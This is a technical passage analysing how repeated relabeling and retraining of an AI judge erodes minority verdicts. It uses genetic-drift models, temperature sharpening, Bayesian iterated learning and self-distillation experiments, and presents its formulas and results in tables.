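$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = p \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p') = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

When ten labels are sampled with a 0.30 probability of the minority verdict, the standard deviation of the minority share is 14 percentage points, so one group may come out at 0.20 and another at 0.50. These errors cancel across many groups but accumulate within each group, because each round uses the previous round's share as its sampling probability. A group that has fallen to 0.20 therefore has no tendency to return to 0.30.

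The product $p(1-p)$ measures how split the judge is. It is 0.25 at 50/50, 0.21 at 70/30 and zero when the judge is certain. Its expected value after one round is

$$\mathbb{E}[p'(1-p')] = p - \left(p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right) = \left(1-\frac1n\right)p(1-p)$$

so each round removes a fraction $1/n$ of what is left, and half of it is gone after about $0.69\,n$ rounds.

Once all $n$ labels are A, the judge gives B a probability of zero, and no later draw can produce B. Every group therefore ends up with a single verdict if the rounds go on long enough. B's average share over groups is still $p$, so that verdict must be B in a fraction $p$ of them. The table shows where groups that start at 0.30 stand after ten rounds.

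| Labels per group | Average probability of B | Expected $p(1-p)$ | Groups with only A left | Groups with only B left | Groups still split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.073 | 49% | 12% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.190 | under 1% | almost none | over 99% |
| Soft labels, any number | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Groups of 100 keep most of the uncertainty in their labels, but their shares of minority verdicts don't all stay near 0.30. After ten rounds, the standard deviation between groups is again 14 percentage points, so a share of 0.15 or 0.45 would not be unusual.

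The second column is the same in every row. With 1,000 groups of ten pairs each, B still has about 30% of the 10,000 labels after ten rounds, give or take a percentage point, although the judge is no longer uncertain in six groups out of ten. Counting Bs across the file would not reveal this loss of uncertainty.

Rarer verdicts disappear sooner. Besides the chance that a single round misses a verdict entirely, there is the chance that it dwindles over several rounds. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the chance of a verdict having vanished by round $k$ is at most

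$$\exp(-n\,p\,g_k) \qquad \text{with } g_1 = 1 \text{ and } g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

By round ten, $g_k$ has fallen to 0.17. The maximum chance of losing B by then depends on $np$, the number of B labels the group would have at the start. If B starts with 5% of the labels, the chance that it is gone within ten rounds can be as high as 42% with 100 labels, but is at most 0.02% with 1,000. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original data.

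### The same process in genetics

Biologists know this recurrence as the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift. Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024), in *Population genetics*, describe the simplest version. A population of fixed size $N$ reproduces in separate generations, each individual carries one variant of a gene (an allele), and each new generation consists of $N$ alleles drawn at random, with replacement, from the previous one. No allele has an advantage, but one eventually takes over, and each allele's probability of doing so equals its starting frequency. In relabeling, verdicts correspond to alleles, and the labels in a group correspond to the population.

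The model is named after Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* credits Fisher with the earliest analysis of chance changes in allele frequencies. Wright took the problem much further, notably in a long 1931 paper.

The link to learning predates current worries about models that train on their own output. In *Structural Drift*, Crutchfield and Whalen (2010) studied a chain of learners. Each learner estimates a model from its teacher's samples, then produces samples for its own student. In the simplest case, a learner flips a biased coin many times, estimates the bias, and passes on a coin with that estimated bias. Eventually the chain produces a coin that always lands on the same side. They were mainly interested in learners that also track the order of the flips, a complication that doesn't arise with a set of separate verdicts.

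They also quote approximate formulas that the geneticists Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta derived in the 1960s for how long the takeover lasts. For a verdict that starts at 0.30, the formulas give an average of about $1.03\,n$ rounds in groups where it dies out and $1.66\,n$ rounds in groups where it wins. That is about 10 and 17 rounds for ten labels, and 103 and 166 rounds for 100 labels.

Researchers have since applied the Wright–Fisher model to model collapse, the deterioration of generative models that train on their own output. Gilestro (2026) notes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that several groups made the connection independently. He shows that retraining on a finite sample is exactly the Wright–Fisher process if the student copies the observed frequencies, and his simulations match the decay formula above to within 0.5%.

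Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small trained network follows the formula in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*. They trained the network to predict sequences that moved among 30 states, then repeatedly retrained it on 100,000 samples of its own predictions until one of the states vanished. Over 100 runs, the first loss came after 311 rounds on average, and the distribution of times was statistically indistinguishable from what pure drift predicts. They also derive that the expected time to the first loss grows in proportion to the sample size. This is good evidence that drift alone can account for the loss when a network fits its data well, although a 30-state sequence is much easier to fit than a set of judgments about chatbot answers.

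Three hundred rounds is far more than anyone is likely to run with a judge. *Position* (2025), an essay on what "model collapse" should mean, makes a similar argument more generally. In the same simple model, the expected number of rounds until only one outcome remains is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the starting distribution. The essay concludes that, taken at face value, this result means total collapse poses "virtually no present threat".

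For judges, that conclusion seems right about common kinds of item but wrong about unusual ones. The relevant sample size is the number of samples the judge averages over, which may be thousands for ordinary refusals and one or two for a request like the Holocaust memoir in emojis. Much of the disagreement is also lost well before every group has collapsed to a single verdict. With ten labels per group, the expected $p(1-p)$ has fallen by about two thirds after ten rounds, when nearly four groups in ten still have both verdicts.

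A labeler who must sample can slow the loss by drawing more labels every round. If round $t$ uses $n_t$ labels, the expected $p(1-p)$ is multiplied by $(1 - 1/n_t)$ in that round, and the product of these factors stays above zero only if the sum of $1/n_t$ is finite. Neither a constant $n$ nor one that grows in proportion to $t$ meets this condition. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, reach the same condition for a wide class of models by treating the student's estimate as a random walk. When the estimate is unbiased, the sample has to grow faster than linearly. Starting from ten labels and doubling every round would preserve 81% of the original $p(1-p)$ indefinitely, but the tenth round would already need 5,120 labels for each group. Storing the probabilities takes much less work, if the interface provides them.

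### Temperature

All of this was at a temperature of 1. At any other setting, the labeler raises the odds of B to the power $1/T$ in every round:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

Each new judge learns the altered odds and the labeler alters them again, so after $t$ rounds the exponent on the original odds is $1/T^t$. At $T = 0.7$, the exponent is 1.4 after one round and nearly 6 after five.

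| Temperature | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The table holds for soft labels that store the sharpened distribution and for sampled labels from a large pool. With 10,000 labels in the group, chance moves B's probability by at most half a percentage point per round, much less than the fall from 0.30 to 0.23. So soft labels protect a minority verdict only if the labeler stores the probabilities at $T = 1$. A temperature of 0.7 does limited damage in a single round, but over five rounds it does almost as much as argmax labels do in one.

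Milder temperatures only delay this. A verdict at 0.30 drops below 1% in round 5 at $T = 0.7$, in round 17 at 0.9 and in round 33 at 0.95. The same arithmetic applies to any step that multiplies the judge's log-odds by a constant factor above 1. For example, if each new judge's log-odds were 5% further from zero than its labels justified, the effect would be the same as setting a temperature of about 0.95.

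Temperatures above 1 err in the other direction, towards 50/50, which matters for the repair that fits one temperature to human ratings. Suppose the original judge was overconfident and a temperature of $T = 2.7$ brought its labels to 70/30. Its successor trains on the corrected labels and already gives 70/30. If the labeler leaves the correction in the pipeline, the next file has B at 0.42 and the one after that at 0.47. The correction was calculated for the original judge, so the labeler has to refit it for the next one or drop it.

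In the genetic analogy, a temperature below 1 acts as selection for whichever verdict is already ahead. Drift moves some groups up and others down, so the dataset's average holds, but selection pushes every 70/30 group the same way, which shifts the average. Selection is also much faster than drift in large groups. With 1,000 labels per round, a verdict at 0.30 takes on the order of 1,000 rounds to disappear through drift, but only five to fall below 1% through selection at $T = 0.7$. Collecting more labels per round doesn't reduce the error from selection.

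Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) prove the general result for any number of outcomes in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*. In the limit of a model that learns its data perfectly, a temperature below 1 drives almost every starting distribution to a single outcome. A temperature above 1 leads to an even spread over some set of outcomes, with the others stuck near zero. In their setting, new samples are added to the old data, so the process is gentler than a relabeling round that discards the previous labels. At $T = 1$ the probabilities then wander only a finite distance, and a larger original dataset keeps them closer to where they began. At other temperatures the original distribution is still eventually lost unless enough outside data keeps coming in. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) try to bound the amount needed in *Preventing Model Collapse*.

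In a parallel case from image generation, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, retrained an image model on its own pictures for six rounds. They interpret the loss of rare words in language models as Wright–Fisher drift, but found that their images deteriorated mainly because of the guidance scale, a setting that trades variety for fidelity to the prompt. High values gave oversaturated pictures with repetitive patterns, and low values gave blurry ones. Pictures deteriorated least at a middle value, which differed for each kind of image. They compare the guidance scale to temperature, but the resemblance is loose. A guidance value of 1 leaves the model's response to the prompt unaltered, much as a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unaltered, yet the pictures still grew blurrier from round to round at that value.

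### A judge that memorizes one draw per item

The $n = 1$ row in the table of groups also applies to the judge that memorizes its frozen samples. That judge becomes certain of A on about 700 of the 1,000 contested pairs and certain of B on the rest.

If the labeler then uses this judge on the same pairs, every draw returns the memorized verdict, so the file from round ten is identical to the file from round one. About 30% of the items keep the minority verdict, and none of the labels record the original uncertainty. In terms of the recurrence, each item is a separate population of size one, and its label is fixed from the first round.

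Memorization also stops temperature from having any further effect, because probabilities of zero and one don't change when the odds are raised to a power. At $T = 0.7$, the first draw gives B on about 23% of the pairs, and that share stays fixed in later rounds. A judge that averaged over all 1,000 pairs would give B only about 0.6% of the time after five rounds. The memorizing judge therefore does much better by the count of B labels, but its confident answer on any particular contested pair still comes from a single random draw made several rounds earlier.

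Most judges will be somewhere in between. Suppose a judge's answer is half the verdict stored for the item and half the average of a very large group, and the labeler samples at $T = 1$. A pair whose last draw was B gets a probability of 0.65 for B, and a pair whose last draw was A gets 0.15. The average of $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.21 to 0.16 in the first round and then stays there, because the group's average keeps each item's probability away from 0 and 1. Pairs switch sides from one round to the next, so the damage is persistent noise in each item's label rather than a permanent loss. Modest memorization is therefore much less harmful than heavy memorization, provided the item has many neighbours.

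None of this applies directly to a run that labels new items every round. How a memorizing judge labels a new pair depends on how it generalizes from the old ones. It would probably be too confident on new pairs as well, and the direction would depend on its stored verdicts for the old pairs that the new one resembles.

### What real training does differently

Unlike the ideal judge, trained networks don't reproduce averages exactly. When Gilestro ran several small networks through the same loop, two that generated sequences lost variety more slowly than drift predicts, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. One that generated images lost variety faster. These results are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect match that Benati and colleagues report. The most likely explanation is that their task was simple enough, and their samples large enough, for the network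 to copy frequencies almost exactly. A biased judge follows a different recurrence.

Training also seldom runs until the judge matches its labels. A developer who starts from the old judge's weights and trains briefly may close only part of the gap. If each round closes half of it, argmax labels reduce a minority verdict's probability from 0.30 to 0.15, then to 0.075, and so on, reaching about 0.01 after five rounds instead of zero after one. For sampled labels, closing half the gap cuts the variance added in each round to a quarter, as if the group had four times as many labels. Light training therefore slows both processes without changing their end points.

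The division into separate groups is also a simplification. A network uses one set of weights for all items, so a change on one kind of pair affects its answers on others. Similarity is a matter of degree, so no one can read $n$ directly off a dataset. This weakens the claim that errors cancel across groups, since an unlucky draw on refusals about hiring may also shift the judge's answers about firing. An unusual item also gains some stability from loosely similar items, so it may do better than the $n = 1$ row suggests.

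Finally, the recurrences assume that each file of labels replaces the last one completely and that no other data enters the loop. Mixing in some of the original labels would change the outcome, because a verdict that had dropped to zero could return.

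## What happens when each new judge brings its own prior

The ideal judge in those recurrences only copies the average of its labels. A real judge starts from a pretrained language model, which makes some patterns of verdicts easier to learn than others. If the new judge treats the B labels on pairs like the hiring pair as mistakes, it will give B less than its share of the labels. The shortfall may be too small to notice in one round, but it recurs every round in the same direction. Researchers who study how languages change worked out the long-run effect almost twenty years ago.

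### Iterated learning

In iterated learning, each learner sees data from the previous learner, infers a rule that could have generated it, and uses that rule to produce data for the next learner. Linguists use this model to study how a language changes over generations. In a relabeling run, the judges are the learners, the label files are the data, and a rule is a hypothesis about how likely each verdict is on each kind of item.

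Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed learners who follow Bayes' rule. Each learner has a prior $P(h)$, the probability it gives to hypothesis $h$ before seeing any data. After seeing a file of labels $d$, it has the posterior

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Griffiths and Kalish describe a learner's prior as the amount of evidence the learner needs before adopting a rule, so it need not be a conscious belief. They also count the built-in bias of any general-purpose learning algorithm as part of the prior. On that reading, a neural network has a prior too, even though it doesn't use a list of hypotheses.

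Suppose each learner draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior. The next hypothesis then depends only on the current one, so the sequence is a Markov chain, with transition probabilities

$$Q(h' \mid h) = \sum_d P(h' \mid d)\,P(d \mid h)$$

If the current learner's hypothesis is distributed according to the prior, the next learner's is distributed as

$$\sum_h Q(h' \mid h)P(h) = \sum_d P(h' \mid d)P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h')P(h') = P(h')$$

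The first step holds because averaging $P(d \mid h)$ over the prior gives $P(d)$. The second is Bayes' rule, and the third holds because the probabilities of all possible files add up to one. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. It also reaches the prior from any starting point if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other. This condition fails when hypotheses are so different, and so free of noise, that data from one could never lead to another.

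The first labels have no influence on where the chain ends. They enter as evidence only once, and each relabeling dilutes them, while the prior acts again in every round.

### Two rules for the hiring pair

Suppose each judge considers only two rules for pairs like the hiring pair. Under "split", each label is B with probability 0.30. Under "clear", A is right and B appears by mistake with probability 0.05. Each judge's prior assigns "clear" a probability of 0.80. Each judge learns from ten labels, chooses one rule, and samples ten labels from that rule for its successor.

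If two of the ten labels are B, the data fit "split" about three times as well as "clear", but the prior favors "clear" strongly enough that its posterior is still 56%. A judge that samples from its posterior adopts "clear" 56% of the time, while one that always takes the most probable hypothesis adopts it every time. With three Bs, the posterior for "clear" drops to 14%, and the judge that takes the most probable hypothesis always adopts "split".

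The original judge in this table follows "split". The middle columns give the probability that the judge after each round still does.

| How judges choose a rule | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Long run | B's average share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the posterior | 69% | 27% | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Take the most probable | 62% | 11% | 4% | 3% | 6% |

Across many runs, the sampling judges converge to the prior's 20%, and would do so even if the original judge had followed "clear". Each judge follows only one rule, so about one run in five would end with a judge that gives B 30%, and the rest with a judge that gives it 5%.

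Judges that take the most probable rule turn an 80% prior for "clear" into 97%. Any prior between 76% and 96% gives the same result, because the judges still infer "clear" from two Bs and "split" from three. Any prior between 28% and 76% leads to 63%, so the process doesn't always strengthen the prior. A prior of 70%, for example, ends up slightly weaker. Griffiths and Kalish found the same insensitivity to the prior's strength in an example with two languages, where over a wide range of priors the outcome depended only on the noise and on how much the languages overlapped.

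With more hypotheses, the magnification can be large. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths modeled languages that assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, with a weak prior preference for using few classes. The four languages that put every meaning in the same class together had 2.3% of the prior probability. After many generations of learners who chose the most probable language, their combined share was 58% when each learner saw ten examples, 70% with six and 84% with three. Kirby's lecture *Innateness and culture*, on the 2007 journal version of this work, shows that a much weaker preference produces an equally strong result.

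### Sampling a rule and sampling a verdict

Both kinds of judge in the example passed on sampled labels. The labeler decides how to turn a judge's probabilities into labels, but training determines how the next judge infers a rule from those labels. Sampling the labels therefore doesn't make the next judge sample from its posterior, and it doesn't prevent magnification.

It is not obvious which kind of learner a trained network resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, can be seen as a search for the most probable hypothesis, which suggests magnification. Different random seeds may lead to different rules, but not necessarily in proportion to the rules' posterior probabilities.

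A network can also learn something between the two rules. After two Bs in ten labels, averaging the rules, weighted by their posterior probabilities, gives B a 16% chance. Griffiths and Kalish show that learners who average over hypotheses produce the same chain of data as learners who sample one, but only if they draw the whole file jointly, as if from one rule. A labeler who draws each verdict separately, with a 16% chance of B, produces a different chain that is closer to genetic drift.

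The convergence proof also assumes that every learner has the same prior. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) came as close to this condition as language models allow by fine-tuning the same base model afresh in each of ten generations, but they call the link to Bayesian learners a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. A developer who continues from the old judge's weights changes the prior every round, and one who switches base models mixes several priors in one chain. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reviews earlier modeling in which the strongest bias tends to prevail when priors are mixed this way.

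### Drift with a pull

For a share of verdicts, the natural hypothesis is a number between 0 and 1 and not one of two rules. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, gave their learners a Beta prior, a standard family of distributions over such numbers. If $K$ of $n$ labels are B, the mean of the learner's posterior is

$$p' = \frac{K + a\,m}{n + a}$$

Here $m$ is B's average share under the prior, and $a$ is the prior's strength, measured in imaginary labels. Reali and Griffiths used priors that treat the two options alike, so their $m$ is one half, but the formula holds for any $m$.

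When learners use this mean, the chain is equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model with mutation, in which an individual occasionally changes type. After a file with no Bs, B now has probability $am/(n+a)$ instead of zero, so a lost verdict can return. Blythe (2011), in *Neutral Evolution*, notes that the exact equivalence depends on several choices, including the form of the prior and the use of the posterior mean.

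The drawback of this rescue is that it steadily pulls B's share towards the prior mean $m$. In each round, the expected gap between the two is multiplied by $n/(n+a)$. The expected gap is the same for learners who sample from the posterior. The table uses a share of 30%, a prior mean of 5% and a prior worth two labels.

| Labels per group | B's average share after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
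|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 15% | 9% |
| 100 | 29.5% | 28% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 29.8% | 29.5% |

The number of labels greatly affects how long the chain takes to reach its endpoint, but not what that endpoint is. A prior this weak would barely affect a common kind of refusal in five rounds, but would determine the verdict on a one-off item almost immediately.

Soft labels hold a share constant only if the judge has no prior. If a judge with a prior treats a soft label of 0.30 as three tenths of a B, $K$ is exactly $0.3n$, and B's share follows the same averages without the random variation.

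### What people did with two words and a coin

Reali and Griffiths tested the theory on people. Thirty students saw six objects ten times each, every time with one of two made-up names, and then chose a name for each object ten times. On average, they roughly reproduced the frequencies they had seen. They chose a name 3.6 times out of ten if it had appeared with the object three times, and 1.6 times if it had appeared twice. Only six of the thirty gave each object the same name all ten times. Judging by one generation, people copy frequencies and have no strong preference for consistency.

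The researchers then ran ten chains of five people, in which one person's choices set the frequencies for the next. By the fourth generation, everyone used a single name for each object. Random copying with ten choices per object would have left about two thirds of the original variation by then, so chance alone poorly explains how quickly the variation disappeared. The best-fitting prior strongly favored nearly always using one name. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes a second study of this kind, which also ended with languages that had lost all their unpredictable variation.

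A control experiment had the opposite result. Fifty people, again in ten chains of five, watched ten coin flips and predicted the next ten. The first person in each chain saw nine of one outcome and one of the other. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved towards an even mix, as expected if people think coins are fair. Drift would not move nine of ten chains towards an even mix, so this is the clearer evidence that the learners' expectations influenced their predictions. In the tenth chain, the first person predicted ten tails after seeing nine, and the later predictions stayed extreme.

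The first of these results is the most worrying for anyone running a relabeling loop. A single-round test would have shown that people preserve a 30% minority quite well, but the minority had disappeared four rounds later.

### Chains of language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran similar chains with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. The model's weights stayed fixed, and each step passed information only through the prompt. In the coin task, GPT-4 read the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. A program then used the predicted share of heads to generate ten new flips for the next step. In another task, GPT-4 read a man's current age and predicted how long he would live, and the program picked a new age at random between 1 and that prediction.

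Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, at a temperature of 1. By their statistical test, the chains converged after 1 to 11 steps, depending on the task. The coin chains began with shares of heads of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and ended mostly near 0 or 1. The researchers interpreted this as GPT-4's prior and noted that it resembled the human results with made-up names. However, the people who predicted coins had moved towards the middle.

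In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) explain how a series of coin-flip estimates can end at all heads or all tails whatever the language model expects of coins. If the model simply repeats the share it has just seen, answering 30 heads in 100 after 3 in 10, the only randomness comes from the program's ten new flips. The share then changes by pure drift until it reaches all heads or all tails. Someone who took this result for the model's beliefs would conclude that it expects every coin to land on the same side every time, which would be odd. Cui and Yu call this kind of apparent belief a "false prior".

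The two explanations differ on whether the starting point affects where a chain ends. In a chain of posterior samplers, its influence fades, whereas a chain of copiers drifts, so one that starts at 3 heads in 10 ends at all heads 30% of the time. Cui and Yu therefore varied the start from 0 to 10 heads, with six models at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Where the coin chains ended |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All heads or all tails, in proportion to the starting share |
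| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku | Around one half, from any start |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly few heads, from any start |
| GPT-4o | All heads |
| Gemma-2-2B | All tails |

GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could move away from zero heads but not from all heads. Gemma avoided predicting all heads. These small biases would barely show in a single prediction, but they determined where every chain ended. On the lifespan task, the starting point stopped mattering for all six models, and their chains converged to similar distributions. The same model can therefore copy its input in one task and rely on its prior in another.

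These models are now old, and neither study used a model as a judge or trained one on the output. But the results show that setting the temperature to 1 doesn't make a model sample from a posterior. GPT-4o-mini's answers were nearly deterministic at that setting.

Chains that pass on whole texts show similar tendencies. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found that repeated retelling can amplify biases too small to matter in one output, and that it pulled texts more strongly toward a particular level of toxicity than toward a particular length. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase or translate sentences, and diversity rose or fell depending on the temperature and the first sentence.

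### How far sampling protects a minority verdict

Sampling at a temperature of 1 puts B labels into each file at the old judge's rate, on average. Whether B keeps that rate depends on the prior of the new judge trained on the file. If that prior also puts B near 30% on such pairs, B's average share stays the same, and B can recover after an unlucky draw. If the prior puts B at 5%, B's share falls towards 5% even when the labeler samples fairly. If the prior is above 30%, B's share rises.

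The prior has to match the kind of disagreement as well as its size. A judge might expect B to be right on three kinds of item in ten and A on the other seven, with no kind of item truly contested. Its prior mean for B is 30%, so B's share of the whole file would hold steady, but each group of similar pairs would drift to nearly all A or nearly all B, as the names did in the chains of students.

Even if a minority share survives, it may no longer reflect the original labels. After enough rounds, a 30% share reflects what was easy for the base model to learn, and it would still be 30% if the people who gave the first labels had split 50/50. The number of rounds this takes depends on $a$, which none of these studies measured for an AI judge. If $a$ is around two labels, a five-round run with hundreds of similar pairs is at little risk. If pretraining has given the judge a prior worth thousands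 of labels, a common kind of item is no safer than the rare kind in the table.

With 100 labels per round instead of ten, a judge in the two-rule example would mistake "split" for "clear" less than once in a thousand rounds. Chazelle and Wang (2016) prove in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that for a discrete set of rules, a slight but steady increase in training data is enough to preserve the original rule indefinitely. A share that can take any value between 0 and 1 is harder to preserve, because neighboring values produce almost the same labels.

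New evidence from outside the chain changes the outcome. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, modeled learners who each observe the world once and pass their whole posterior to a successor, who uses it as a prior. If the transfer is accurate, the chain learns as much as a single learner who had seen all the evidence, but if it loses too much, later learners do worse than the first because they inherit a confident but wrong starting point. A relabeling run in which every label comes from the previous judge has no new observations to accumulate.

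## Experiments that repeated the labeling and training

The longest runs of this kind come from image classification, where researchers call the process self-distillation. A model trains on the probabilities that an earlier model of the same design gave to a set of photographs, then labels the same photographs for the next model. Trained networks' probabilities drift from round to round even when nobody sharpens or samples them, whereas an ideal judge's soft labels, stored at a temperature of 1, would keep a 30% minority at 30% indefinitely.

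### Why repeated soft labels get simpler

In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) identified one cause of the drift as regularization, the part of training that favors simple functions. In their theory, training in each round finds the simplest function that fits the labels to within a fixed error. That function doesn't fit the labels exactly, so its predictions are slightly simpler than the labels. The next model trains on those predictions and simplifies them again.

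Any set of labels is a sum of patterns across the items. Let $z_k$ be the strength of pattern $k$ in the labels, and let $d_k$ measure how easily the model can fit that pattern. One round of training changes the strength to

$$z_k' = \frac{d_k}{d_k + c}\, z_k$$

where $c$ is a positive number that depends on how much error the training allows. Every pattern shrinks, and the ones that are hardest to fit shrink fastest. Suppose $c$ is 0.05, an easy pattern has $d_k = 1$ and a hard one has $d_k = 0.1$. After one round, 95% of the easy pattern and 67% of the hard one remain. After five rounds the figures are 78% and 13%, and after ten they are 61% and 2%. In the full theory $c$ tends to grow as the labels shrink, which speeds up the later rounds. Eventually a function that predicts zero for every item is within the permitted error, and from then on every model predicts zero.

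This can be applied to a judge by scoring a verdict of A as +1 and B as −1, so that 70/30 becomes 0.4 and 50/50 becomes 0. An easy pattern might be a general preference for responses that refuse dangerous requests, and a hard one might be the exception for requests like the hiring one, where people are more divided. All the pairs move toward 50/50 as the easy pattern shrinks, but the hiring pair also moves toward the split the judge gives ordinary refusals, perhaps 95/5, as the hard pattern disappears. Repeated soft labels could therefore raise or lower the 30%, depending on which effect is larger.

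Mobahi and colleagues tested the theory by training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, datasets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. They ran more than ten rounds, started each round from new random weights, and repeated the whole chain ten times. Test accuracy rose at first and then declined, while accuracy on the original training labels fell. Earlier studies had stopped after one or two rounds and seen only the improvement. A developer who saw a judge's accuracy improve over two rounds might likewise expect ten rounds to improve it further.

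The theory assumes squared error, but the networks behaved similarly with the cross-entropy loss that judges normally use. Stopping a single training run early did not reproduce the effect. New networks trained only until they reached the same training loss as the self-distilled networks had different test accuracy.

The drift stops in one case, when the judge memorizes its frozen samples and the next round uses the same items. Because the judge fits its labels exactly, it returns them unchanged in the next round.

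Accuracy also improved when the researchers ran the chain with argmax labels, which surprised them. They suggest a link to learning from noisy labels, which fits the later proof by Das and colleagues that retraining on argmax predictions can correct random errors. But the researchers' networks fitted the training set so closely that taking the argmax changed only a small fraction of the labels, and each photograph has one official answer. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that argmax labels are harmless on pairs where the judge is split 70/30.

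### Labels that turn into averages

Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, worked out where the probabilities go when the loss is cross-entropy. They considered a model that trains only its last layer on top of fixed features, and assumed that any two items of the same class are equally similar. They also replaced the softmax with a straight-line approximation, which agreed well with numerical solutions that did not use it. The prediction for item $i$ after $t$ rounds is then a weighted sum of three distributions:

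$$y_i^{(t)} = a^t\, e_i + (b^t - a^t)\,\bar{e} + (1 - b^t)\,u$$

Here $e_i$ is the item's original label, $\bar{e}$ is the average original label in the item's true class, and $u$ is the uniform distribution over the classes. The constants $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, and $b$ is larger than $a$ when items of the same class resemble each other more than they resemble items of other classes. In round 1, the model trains on the original labels.

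In one of their illustrations, with ten classes of 100 items each, $a$ is about 0.49 and $b$ is about 0.66, which gives the following weights.

| Round | Item's own label | Average over its class | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| 5 | 3% | 10% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 98.3% |

The item's own label loses influence much faster than the class average does. If that label is wrong, the labels of neighboring items can therefore outweigh it and make the model's leading answer correct. Meanwhile, the probabilities become nearly even, so by round 10 the leading answer is barely ahead of the others, although accuracy may be at its highest.

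Averaging would at first help a judge trained on frozen samples. Among the 1,000 contested pairs, a pair whose sampled label was B would move toward the group's 70/30 split, which the old judge had originally given it. Flattening would then move the labels away from that split and toward 50/50. With much lighter regularization, say $b = 0.95$, a 30% minority would rise to 35% after five rounds and 38% after ten. A verdict that started at 3% would reach 14% after five rounds, so items that almost nobody disputes would begin to look contested.

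The formula includes the even spread because the researchers assumed that all labels are equally common. If A were the more common verdict in the dataset, the same algebra would pull every pair first toward the dataset's overall split and only later toward 50/50.

Jeong and Chung tested accuracy on CIFAR-100 after replacing most of the training labels with random wrong ones. They used a pretrained ResNet-34 network and trained a new last layer in each round.

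| Training labels | 70% wrong | 80% wrong | 85% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original noisy labels (round 1) | 51.2% | 42.7% | 35.3% |
| Soft labels, round 2 | 52.9% | 44.8% | 38.3% |
| Soft labels, round 3 | 52.7% | 44.9% | 38.2% |
| Soft labels, round 4 | 52.7% | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| Top two labels, one round | 52.0% | 47.5% | 42.2% |

Nearly all the benefit of soft labels came from the first relabeling. In the method in the last row, the student's label gives one half each to the teacher's two most likely classes. This method did best when the noise was heaviest, because the correct class was often ranked second. It is useless with only two verdicts, since every pair would be labeled 50/50.

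### Less certain with each generation

Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 for ten generations, using only the previous model's soft labels at a temperature of 1. The average entropy of the predictions on the training images rose over the generations, meaning the models became less confident. Test accuracy also generally rose, and the negative log-likelihood on the test set improved.

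The proposed explanation is that a trained classifier gives the correct class far more probability than any other, and training usually stops before the student fully matches those probabilities. Each student is therefore slightly less confident than its teacher. The effect is similar to using a temperature slightly above 1, although the labeler did not set one.

Lower confidence helped here because the first model was too confident, but it would not help a judge that already matched the human split. Zhang and Sabuncu also got the benefit without repeated relabeling, by raising the temperature of a single teacher's labels and training one generation of students on them. The best of these students gained much more accuracy than ten generations at a temperature of 1 had. The negative log-likelihood also improved, until the temperature was so high that the labels were no longer confident enough.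 There is little reason to use relabeling to make a judge less confident, because a temperature fitted to human ratings does this in one step and can be checked.

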